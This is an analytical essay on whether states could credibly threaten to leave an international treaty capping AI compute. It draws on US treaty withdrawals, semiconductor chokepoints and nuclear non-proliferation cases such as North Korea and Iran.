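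A government that does accept the danger also has a reason to hide that belief. If its ministers say publicly that fears of uncontrollable AI are exaggerated, the other parties can't easily tell whether they mean it, and its threat to leave becomes more believable. The other parties might learn more from the state's spending on safety research and its past treatment of inspectors than from speeches.

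The argument also applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to build it from an effort to keep a general technological lead. A state with no wish to build superintelligence might still leave because the cap prevents it from training a better model for its factories or its army. It could fully accept their reasoning and still mean its threat. The other parties might respond as if it meant to build superintelligence, because they couldn't see where it planned to stop.

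### One exit after another

An exit can also do harm by changing what the remaining members do. Scher and colleagues warn that if one country withdraws and races to superintelligence, others might follow. In the trust dilemma, each departure raises the remaining members' estimate of r, because at least one state is now openly racing and others may be preparing to. Members that were content to stay may then do better to leave, even though their own chips, beliefs and preferences have not changed.

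This can make an otherwise minor exit matter. Suppose the others would lose 20 directly from a departure, q is 0.5 and D is 15. They should refuse the demand, because qL is only 10. Now suppose the departure also has a 30% chance of bringing down the agreement, which would lose them a further 200. L rises to 80 and qL to 40, so on these numbers they should concede. But conceding could also encourage other members to make threats, and if that effect were large enough, it would raise D above 40.

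Whether others follow should depend on who leaves. American companies would have little reason to abandon a cap if the minister's country left, but they would press hard to be released from it if China did. They would do so even in the first world, where a Chinese exit alone would do little harm for some months. If the United States responded by resuming development, both countries would be moving towards any absolute danger their governments had underestimated.

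The remaining members can also loosen an agreement without abandoning it. The Washington Naval Treaty ended for all its parties when Japan's notice took effect, but the United States, Britain and France had already signed a replacement in London in March 1936. It limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, or 16 if any of the Washington powers had failed to join by April 1937. Japan stayed out, so the limit rose to 16 inches, and in 1938 the three countries raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Members of an AI treaty could raise a compute cap in similar steps after an exit. That might be enough to preserve a military balance, but if the danger came from reaching some absolute level of compute, each step would bring the members closer to it.

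## How credible an exit threat by the United States or another chokepoint holder would be

If the letter threatening withdrawal came from Washington instead of the minister, the other nineteen governments would risk losing the member that could do most to wreck the agreement by leaving. According to premise 4 of the dependence argument, they would also have little way to punish the United States, because a chokepoint holder that left would face nothing comparable to a cut-off.

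### What Washington would keep

If the United States left an AI treaty, it would still have most of the world's AI compute, the leading chip designers and cloud companies, and the best models. Published plans for penalising states outside an AI agreement mostly depend on these same assets. Belfield suggests that states that control the chip supply chain could withhold advanced chips from "compute havens", countries that offer developers a base free of regulation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which also produced the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter countries from refusing to join. A US exit would create the world's largest compute haven and deprive the coalition trying to punish it of the cloud companies and most of the chip designers.

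If the United States left an AI treaty, it could also refuse to supply chips to members that tried to enforce it. It used similar pressure after leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, when it threatened European companies with sanctions if they kept trading with Iran. The deal's remaining members wanted that trade to continue, and European governments set up a payment channel to get around the sanctions, but most large companies left Iran anyway.

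An American president faces few domestic obstacles to leaving a treaty. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not specify how to leave one. Congress and the president usually shared the decision in the nineteenth century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). A president first ended treaty provisions alone in 1899, and this became normal during the twentieth century. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that Congress may not restrict the president's power to withdraw. It was defending Trump's exit from the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a 2019 law required.

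Most legal scholars accept that a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the withdrawal complies with international law, according to Lawfare. The *Yale Law Journal* essay *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* rejects this view, arguing that it rests on little more than recent practice. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Congress has tried to stop the president from leaving one treaty, NATO, with a 2023 law that forbids withdrawal without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Lawyers who met congressional staff in July 2026 thought a president who ignored the law would have a weak legal case, but they had trouble finding anyone with standing to sue. Their candidates included Americans employed by NATO itself, perhaps fewer than 100 people, and a Virginia university with a NATO contract (Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO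 Withdrawal* (2026)). An exit from an AI agreement might injure even fewer Americans in a way a court would recognise. AI companies could easily afford to sue, but many of them would gain from the exit.

### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber offers a reason why such a state can get its way without threatening anyone. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argued that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) because they were afraid of being left behind, although they intensely disliked it and nobody had coerced them. In *Ruling the World* he called the cause "go-it-alone power", which those who benefit from an arrangement have if they would still benefit when the losers stayed out.

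Suppose a country values the existing situation at 50, joining a new arrangement at 40, and standing aside while its neighbours go ahead at 30. Once its neighbours go ahead, it can no longer keep the existing situation, so it joins voluntarily and ends up worse off than before.

An American exit threat could put the nineteen in the same position. They might value the current agreement at 50, the agreement with Washington's demand met at 40, and a world in which the United States resumes unrestricted development at 30. If they believe the threat, they have to choose between 40 and 30. The minister's threat doesn't force that choice, because the others could refuse him, lose his country and keep an agreement worth almost 50.

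The power of a US threat to leave depends on the United States being better off outside the agreement, even after the other parties have reacted. Its past exits from other agreements are some guide to how often US governments have thought the country would be better off leaving.

### The record of American exits

| Agreement | American exit | What Washington wanted first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
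| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | June 2002 | Russian consent to amend the treaty or end it jointly | Russia abandoned START II, an arms treaty not yet in force |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | tougher terms, with a deadline for European governments | Iran broke the deal's enrichment limits from July 2019 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | August 2019 | Russian compliance within 60 days | both countries were free to deploy the missiles it had banned |
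| Open Skies Treaty | November 2020 | Russian compliance, with a vague offer to reconsider | Russia left in December 2021 |
| Paris Agreement | November 2020 | better terms for the United States | no other party left; the United States returned in February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, again | January 2026 | nothing | no other party gave notice |

The United States threatened to leave the Iran deal and the INF Treaty to gain leverage, set a deadline each time, and left when the deadline passed. It bargained less over Open Skies and the Paris Agreement. President George W. Bush's officials spent much of 2001 trying to negotiate changes to the ABM Treaty, but his main aim was to build missile defences, and leaving the treaty allowed him to do that.

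The most recent exits have had even less to do with bargaining. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the UN climate convention on which the Paris Agreement rests. In his memorandum, he called membership contrary to American interests and made no demands of the other members (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). Only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, 2026). In September the United States left a European anti-corruption body that only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026).

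None of these exits led an ally to restrict supplies to the United States. The harm came mainly from rivals that were no longer held to the limits. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, though American officials had accused it of violating the INF Treaty for years before the exit, so it might have built such weapons anyway. This suggests that if Washington left an AI agreement, it should worry less about allies cutting off supplies than about what China would do next.

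The table leaves out threats that worked, because the United States did not leave in those cases. In 2018 Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union, the body that sets the rules for international mail. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that he won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the notice before it took effect. After he threatened to leave NATO the same year, other members sped up their defence spending. He also threatened to withdraw from NAFTA if Congress did not pass its replacement, according to *Putting Canada in the penalty box* (2019), and Congress passed it.

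Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some counts, states never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organisations. Some of these states stayed after getting what they wanted, so not all of the unfulfilled threats were bluffs. The figure also covers organisations of every kind, few of which restrict anything as valuable as advanced AI.

### A believable threat and a doubtful promise

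The other parties pay for a concession in order to keep the state in. Frequent exits make its threats easier to believe, but they also make the others doubt that it would stay after a concession. The earlier rule, under which they should concede if qL is greater than D, assumed that a concession always works. Let q′ be the chance that the state leaves even though the others have conceded. They then do better to concede only if

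(q − q′)L > D

Suppose L is 100 and D is 15. A habitual leaver might have a 90% chance of leaving if refused and an 80% chance of leaving even after a concession. Conceding is then worth only 10, which is less than D, so the others should refuse. A state with a better reputation might have a 30% chance of leaving if refused and a 5% chance after a concession. Its threat is less credible, but conceding is worth 25, so the others should concede. A reputation for leaving can therefore reduce a state's bargaining power.

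American politics makes q′ hard to keep low. Brookings reports that participants at the July 2026 meeting observed that each administration now tends to undo its predecessor's commitments, which makes American treaty promises less credible. Individual politicians can change position too. Marco Rubio co-sponsored the law against leaving NATO when he was a senator, but as secretary of state in 2026 he said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with the alliance after the Iran war, according to Arab News' *Can Trump pull the US out of NATO?*. However, the United States did stay in the Universal Postal Union after it got what it wanted.

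A member can also damage an agreement without formally leaving it. One participant told the meeting that European governments worry less that the United States will leave NATO than that it will paralyse the alliance from inside, for example by blocking decisions or withholding appointments. It could do the same to an AI inspectorate, and a law against withdrawal would not stop it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell of GovAI and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both AI policy research groups, study a closely related promise. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which would give those rivals less reason to start a preventive war. They find two main difficulties.

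They call one the *power shift* problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a government that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. In their model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. In the earlier credibility table, leaving is worth 65 to the chokepoint holder and staying is worth 50, so an extra penalty of 15 would remove the gain from leaving. If progress in AI doubled E from 70 to 140, the gain would rise to 85, and the penalty would have to be nearly six times as large.

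The other difficulty is *type shift*, a change in what the government wants. Officials leave, elections bring in new ones, and power may change those who stay. In the model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance of a turn to aggression is no greater than its loss from the war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it would tolerate a 20% chance. It might well think that one American election carries a higher chance than that.

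Spending money to show good faith doesn't solve either problem, because an aggressive government would spend as much to keep its rivals from reacting until it was ready. Public promises work somewhat better because breaking them damages a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow, though the idea is still speculative. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips suit this better than money because they can stay in escrow indefinitely and still be useful. Agreeing on the number of chips would be hard, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept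 such an arrangement today.

An escrow in an AI treaty would deliberately make the United States dependent, like a state that rents its computing abroad. This would make its promise to stay more credible and its threat to leave less credible, so a president who valued the threat would have good reason to refuse the escrow.

Their nearer-term measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. They expect each measure to be weak alone, but together the measures might still reassure a rival that is unsure whether the United States could dominate it or would want to. For treaty exit, the nearest equivalent would be a law like the one on NATO. Such a law might not survive in court, but a president would at least have to break it openly.

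### Could allies make the United States pay?

Like other countries, the United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory for its best AI chips, so premise 4 is wrong if it means that the United States doesn't depend on other countries. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the American stock of chips would shrink by about 28% in two years at the wear rate assumed earlier. With deliveries, it might grow about sixfold over the same period.

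A full allied cut-off could therefore do great damage. If C for the United States were 40 instead of 10, with S at 50 and E at 70, the tipping point would be 20/40, or 0.5. To deter Washington from leaving, the allies would have to convince it that a cut-off was more likely than not. If it put the chance at 5%, leaving would be worth 68, compared with 50 for staying, and its threat to leave would be credible despite its dependence. The United States differs from the minister's country mainly in p, the chance that anyone would act.

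There are good reasons to expect p to be low. North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, so a cut-off would hurt the company at least as quickly as its customers. Washington could retaliate by withholding American chipmaking tools and design software from the factories. The governments concerned also rely on American protection, and they would be punishing the United States for a withdrawal that the agreement allows.

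A simulation gives weak support for this. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had language models play 13 governments, companies and other groups in the dispute over the 2022 American chip controls. The actors formed 77 coalitions to carry out joint projects, and none included members from both the American and Chinese sides. The swing states, including Taiwan and the countries that make chipmaking tools, joined the Western bloc. But language models probably reproduce what people have written about these governments. The simulation also did not include the United States leaving a treaty, and that might shift loyalties.

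American dependence on foreign suppliers may also decline. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and the American company Micron makes advanced memory. But new factories take years to build, and a president who left the treaty in the meantime would still need Taiwan's chips.

China is the supplier most willing to hurt the United States, and its rare-earth controls have already made Washington retreat twice. China could use them again if the United States left the treaty, but it might prefer to accept the exit because it would then be free to drop its own limits.

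### China without limits

China's freedom to drop its own limits is probably the greatest harm the United States would suffer by leaving. Suppose that staying is worth 50 to the United States, that E is 70 if China keeps to its limits and 40 if it drops them, and that other countries' responses subtract 5 in either case. Leaving is then worth more than staying only if the chance that China drops its limits is below one half. If that chance is 90%, leaving is worth 38 and the American threat is a bluff, even though the United States controls more of the supply chain than anyone else.

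The result depends on how Washington rates its chances in an unrestricted race. If it valued that race at 60 instead of 40, leaving would be worth 56 even with a 90% chance that China joined in. A government that trusts its ninefold compute advantage might value the race that highly, but one that expects China to copy its models or steal their weights would be more cautious.

The credibility of an American exit threat also depends on whether the United States expects to keep its lead. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw from international organisations, because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. An American government that saw its lead shrinking under a cap might therefore threaten to leave early, or it might keep the cap for fear of being overtaken outside the agreement.

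Fear of the technology weakens the American threat further. *The Coalition*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argues that rivals would cooperate because they would see superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis. One precedent it cites is the alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. If the United States had joined a treaty because it feared superintelligence, leaving would revive that danger, so the other members could dismiss its threat to leave as a bluff, as in the trust dilemma.

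An American threat to leave would be most credible if Washington no longer believed in the danger that justified the treaty. A single election could bring that about if it brought in a president who thought the danger exaggerated, and other governments would then have to reconsider whether the United States would stay. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists returned to civil war after Japan's defeat removed their shared enemy, although their hostility to each other had not changed.

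### The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

The smaller chokepoint holders have no frontier AI developer, so other members would lose little if one of them stopped observing a compute cap, but much more if it stopped exporting. A government can threaten to leave without threatening to withhold supply, or the reverse. The Dutch government could stop ASML's exports while remaining a member, unless the agreement forbade that, or it could leave and keep exporting.

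Leaving would give a chokepoint holder new power over supply mainly if the agreement restricted exports. Suppose members had promised not to sell EUV lithography machines to outsiders. The Netherlands could then threaten to leave and sell them to whoever would pay. Other members would take this threat seriously, but the United States could probably prevent the sales, since ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. If the Netherlands instead threatened to withhold machines, chipmakers would have time to respond unless the threat also covered parts and servicing.

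**Taiwan** could do the fastest damage, but it might not be a party to the treaty, because few governments recognise it as a state and China would object to its signature. Its only leverage would then be its chip supply, which it has used cautiously. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended them two days later to allow talks. Many Taiwanese hope that the world's need for their chips will deter a Chinese attack or bring help if one comes, an idea known as the silicon shield. Restricting exports to the United States would be far more dangerous for Taiwan because it would put that protection at risk by withholding chips from the country most likely to help.

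A dispute between Japan and South Korea in 2019 involved both the use of a chokepoint and a threat to leave an agreement. In July, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. In August South Korea gave notice that it would end a military intelligence-sharing pact with Japan, and demanded that Japan lift the controls. The United States wanted its two allies to keep sharing intelligence about North Korea, so it pressed South Korea to stay. South Korea suspended its notice in November, hours before the pact was due to end, and got little more than talks in return. Japan did not lift the controls until March 2023.

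The supply threat was not very successful either. South Korean chipmakers kept producing and looked for other sources of the chemicals, including domestic ones. Japan also makes most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print patterns, so a complete export ban could do more harm. But a ban aimed at American chip supplies would set Japan against the country that guarantees its defence.

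South Korea has the same problem, and Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory factories in China that need American permission to receive new equipment. If Seoul withheld memory from Nvidia, Washington could refuse that permission, and Nvidia could buy what Micron was able to supply. American AI companies would still suffer a serious shortage, but the threat would be hard to believe unless South Korea thought something more important than its alliance was at stake.

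### Plans to use middle-power leverage

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to dominate the world economy afterwards. It advises democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to exploit America's need for their help against China before their own position weakens. They would be bargaining over supply and support, not threatening to leave a treaty.

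America's allies would have leverage only while Washington needed their help. If Washington promised them a share of the benefits and then built superintelligence, that need would end, and they would face Patell and Guest's power shift problem. They would do better to ask for things they could keep, such as data centres on their own territory, than for promises about the distant future. Those data centres would still depend on American chips as long as the allies had no chip designs of their own.

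Under a bolder plan, middle powers would form a coalition to stop every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Its supporters think a country that cannot compete in the race will otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope the winner respects its independence. A coalition that included all four smaller chokepoint holders could stop production of nearly every leading AI chip, which no member would dare to do alone.

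Critics reply that Washington would not have to face the whole coalition at once. It could offer one member a trade deal, threaten another's security guarantee, and make it attractive to be the first to give in. The plan's supporters suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, and accept that the plan would work only if the governments were deeply convinced of the danger. Japan and the Netherlands took months to follow the US chip controls of October 2022 even with US encouragement, and under this plan they would have to agree despite US opposition.

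## Nuclear exit threats and the part supply dependence played in them

Premise 5 of the dependence argument is that states which left nuclear treaties, or threatened to, faced weaker supply penalties than a chip importer would. Most of the evidence comes from the NPT, which forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only member that has given notice of withdrawal. Iran has threatened to leave many times and was still a member in late November 2026. South Korea and Taiwan depended far more on American supplies, and in the 1970s both gave up weapons work under American pressure without giving notice.

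### North Korea gives notice

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for selling it power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered them. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) reports that by 1992 North Korea had built its own 5-megawatt reactor, a plant to make the fuel, and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, were under construction. All three reactors were much like those in which Britain made plutonium for its first warheads in the 1950s.

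In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, took samples which implied that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings of a type normally used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. When the IAEA asked to inspect them, the government called them military installations and refused, much as the minister's government does in the hypothetical case. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board gave North Korea three months to comply. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March.

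The other parties responded mildly. On 11 May the UN Security Council voted to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, a day before the exit would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. The official North Korean account, KCNA (2003), says that the United States promised in return not to use or threaten force, and that North Korea agreed to suspend its exit only for as long as it thought necessary.

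A year later the two sides came close to war. North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of past plutonium production. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang in June 1994, and the talks that followed led to the Agreed Framework in October.

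North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium plants, dismantle them later and stay in the NPT. The United States promised to arrange two modern 1,000-megawatt reactors, which would cost about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half. It also promised easier trade, a formal assurance against nuclear attack, and fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. The two disputed buildings, which had started the crisis, would stay closed to inspectors until much of the reactor project was complete. Fischer reports that observers took this to mean at least five to seven years.

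So North Korea gained from its threat. Critics in Washington complained that it was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. Fischer adds that nobody seemed able to offer a credible alternative.

### What made the threat believable

North Korea's strongest asset was its unfinished 50-megawatt reactor, due for completion in 1995. By Fischer's figures, it could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The reactor was designed to use graphite that North Korean industry could refine and natural uranium that North Korea mined at home, so no foreign supplier could stop it by withholding fuel.

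KCNA presents this independence as a deliberate choice. It says Western export controls blocked the purchase of better reactors and the Soviet deal of 1985 went no further than a land survey, so the country turned to a design that needed nothing from abroad. The timing does not quite fit, because North Korea had started building the small reactor around 1980. Still, the account is consistent with the argument that denying technology to a state encourages it to build its own.

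Suppliers of nuclear goods could therefore add almost nothing to C in the credibility test. The IAEA did suspend its technical assistance to North Korea in June 1994, but North Korea responded three days later by giving notice that it would leave the agency too.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the rest of the North Korean economy relied heavily on China, which supplied most of the country's imported oil and much of its food. A Chinese cut-off would have been devastating, but China was unlikely to impose one because it feared a war or a collapse on its border. Premise 5 is therefore right about the supplies that went into the bomb programme. For the economy as a whole, C was high and p was low, as they would be for a chip importer whose supplier was reluctant to cut it off.

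It was less clear that North Korea wanted to leave. An analyst who visited in May 1993 wrote in Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* that the country was choosing between building a deployed arsenal and keeping a small nuclear option in return for concessions. The Americans did not need to know which it would choose. Fischer writes that they could tolerate some doubt about past plutonium but not the production of more. L was therefore large enough to justify concessions even if q was modest.

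The payment secured a freeze that limited how many nuclear weapons North Korea could build. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the freeze North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. The 50-megawatt reactor alone would have made enough plutonium for 40 to 80 weapons in eight years, so 100 is plausible if the 200-megawatt reactor had also started operating.

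### The oil stops, and North Korea leaves

Supporters of the Agreed Framework expected the new reactors to make North Korea dependent on foreign suppliers. The reactors would have burned imported low-enriched uranium and supplied a large part of the country's electricity. North Korea had been self-sufficient, but its suppliers would then have been able to punish it. Patell and Guest's proposed chip escrow is designed to expose the United States in a similar way.

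The plan never reached that stage. The project was years late, and the consortium in charge poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002. The main thing Washington could still withhold was the fuel oil, up to 500,000 tonnes a year.

In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. On 14 November the consortium announced that it would suspend oil deliveries from December until North Korea took credible steps to end the programme (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993.

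The suppliers stopped the oil before North Korea left, which helps to explain why stopping it didn't keep North Korea in. Suppose membership was worth 35 to North Korea with the oil and 25 without it, and leaving was worth 30. North Korea would then have reason to stay only while the oil flowed. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 10 January 2003* (2003) reports that North Korea said it might reverse its decision if the oil resumed, which fits this reading.

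Oil was probably only part of the explanation. North Korea had worked on enrichment while still receiving the deliveries, so the oil had not secured its full compliance. President Bush had put the country in his "axis of evil", and the US military was preparing to invade Iraq. Some American officials also wanted the deal to fail. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment was the "hammer" he had been looking for.

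Even so, the case is a warning to chip suppliers that punishing a state while it is still in the treaty can use up their leverage.

North Korea also had less to fear from an attack by the time it left. American intelligence had concluded that the country probably already had at least one nuclear weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2002). But on the day North Korea announced its withdrawal, its UN ambassador told reporters that it had no intention of producing any (United Nations, *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2003). It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until that year, and then for missile and nuclear tests rather than for the exit.

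### Iran threatens and stays

Iran's nuclear programme is also largely its own. It makes its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from designs it bought from a Pakistani smuggling network. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Russia built and fuels the power reactor at Bushehr, but that plant has supplied only a small share of Iran's electricity, so a nuclear supply cut-off would do Iran little harm.

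Yet Iran has not left the treaty. Its foreign minister threatened in January 2020 to withdraw if European governments took the nuclear dispute to the Security Council. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors but remained a member.

The threats escalated that August, when Britain, France and Germany prepared to restore the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Manouchehr Mottaki, a lawmaker and former foreign minister, said parliament was ready to leave the NPT if the sanctions returned, according to AL-Monitor's *Iranian lawmaker says reimposition of UN sanctions will lead to NPT withdrawal* (2025). The three governments started the process anyway on 28 August. Adnkronos' *Iran* (2025) reported that another lawmaker, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, then announced that parliament would approve an exit bill the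 following week.

The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Iran said it would suspend a new inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's threat to leave had not deterred the Europeans, and Iran did not follow through by giving notice of withdrawal.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, attacking Tehran and other cities. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that an Iranian member of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill a few weeks before the NPT's members met in New York in late April to review the treaty. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the 60 days it allowed for a final agreement ran out on 17 August without one.

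In September Haji-Deligani submitted another exit bill, almost thirteen months after promising quick approval of the first. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its choice would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In the same interview, he listed Iran's terms for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade.

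By November Rezaei had narrowed the condition, saying that Iran could leave if military attacks resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)). Press TV's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts* (2026) reported that the Assembly, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, had called for the country to consider withdrawal. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported on 23 November that the head of parliament's security committee had promised to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided. The same day, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that Iran had not decided to withdraw and was still a party (Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026)).

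If nuclear suppliers have so little hold on Iran, it must have other reasons to stay in the treaty. One likely reason is that Iran already has much of the freedom it would gain by leaving, because it has restricted inspections while remaining a member. E may therefore not be far above S. Leaving would still add some freedom, but it would also give Iran's enemies a new justification for bombing it.

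Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's security committee, made this argument more sharply in September. He said Iran should leave the treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even announcing an exit or debating one in parliament could bring further harm and distance China and Russia from Iran. He added that Iran would not withdraw because higher officials had instructed against it (Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026)).

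The credibility test shows why it matters whether a state gets a weapon before or after it leaves. Suppose staying (S) is worth 20, leaving without being attacked (E) is worth 50, and the loss from an attack is 60. If the chance of attack after an exit is 70%, leaving is worth only 8, so the threat is a bluff. If a finished weapon reduces that chance to 20%, leaving is worth 38 and the threat is credible. North Korea probably had a weapon when it left, which fits Ardestani's reasoning. But a state that follows his advice has to break the treaty before it can safely leave, and inspectors may catch it first.

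China also buys most of Iran's oil exports, so Iran depends on it as a customer. This is closer to the exporter's dependence that Hirschman described than to a chip importer's dependence on its suppliers. Nuclear suppliers had little power over Iran or North Korea, while China had a great deal of economic power over both but little wish to use it.

### South Korea and Taiwan back down

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. His officials negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, the United States began to examine buyers of such equipment more closely.

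South Korea needed American help in nearly every part of its plan for nuclear power. The US Export-Import Bank was due to lend it money for a second power reactor, which an American company would build. American officials made clear that the loan, further nuclear cooperation and the security relationship were at risk. Canada also put pressure on Seoul over Canadian reactor sales. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976. Some weapons-related research continued, but without the plant it had no ready source of plutonium.

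Taiwan had gone further in that it had a Canadian research reactor, running since 1973, that was well suited to making plutonium. It was also building power reactors that would need American fuel, and it relied on American arms against China. In September 1976, under pressure from Washington, its government promised not to reprocess used fuel. The Americans demanded more changes the following year, and Taiwan shut down its reprocessing work.

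Taiwan's engineers later resumed some of the work in secret, until a senior nuclear official defected to the United States in January 1988 and Washington had the research reactor closed. Dependence made Taiwan give way each time someone caught it, but didn't stop it from trying again.

Neither case involved a treaty exit, and the United States applied pressure through reactors, fuel, money and protection together, so it is hard to say how much the fuel mattered. Both cases are still evidence against the claim that nuclear technology in general frees a state from its suppliers. If Park had threatened in 1976 to leave the treaty he had just ratified, he would have risked both his nuclear power programme and his alliance with the United States.

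South Koreans are again debating whether their country should have nuclear weapons. Polls regularly find that around 70% support the idea, and President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that the country might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew. Opponents reply that South Korea could lose its reactor fuel if it left the NPT. The country imports all its enriched uranium, and its 26 power reactors generate roughly 30% of its electricity.

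A fuel cut-off would take time to hurt South Korea. Its main type of reactor runs for about eighteen months between refuellings, and fuel is easy to store, so a cut-off resembles an embargo on new chips more than the loss of a cloud account. The damage would eventually be severe, though South Korea could reduce it by enriching its own uranium. In November 2025 the United States said that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment there. Enrichment plants would also make a later exit threat more believable, even if nobody built them for that purpose.

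### The threats that nobody makes

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why cases like these attract less attention than North Korea. American laws of 1976 and 1977 required the government to cut off aid to states that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology without accepting safeguards, so governments considering a bomb could now expect a penalty. Miller argues that states that depended heavily on the United States mostly never started, while those with few American ties went ahead and were sanctioned. Sanctions then looked useless because they were imposed on the states they could hurt least.

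Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, comparing how much each depended on the United States for its economy and security with whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons. More dependent countries were less likely to start a programme once the threat of sanctions had become credible in the late 1970s. Miller also used a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

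Suppose twenty governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and give up the idea for fear of sanctions, while the other five go ahead, are sanctioned and never yield. An observer who counts only the sanctions imposed would find five failures in five attempts, even though the policy stopped three-quarters of the programmes.

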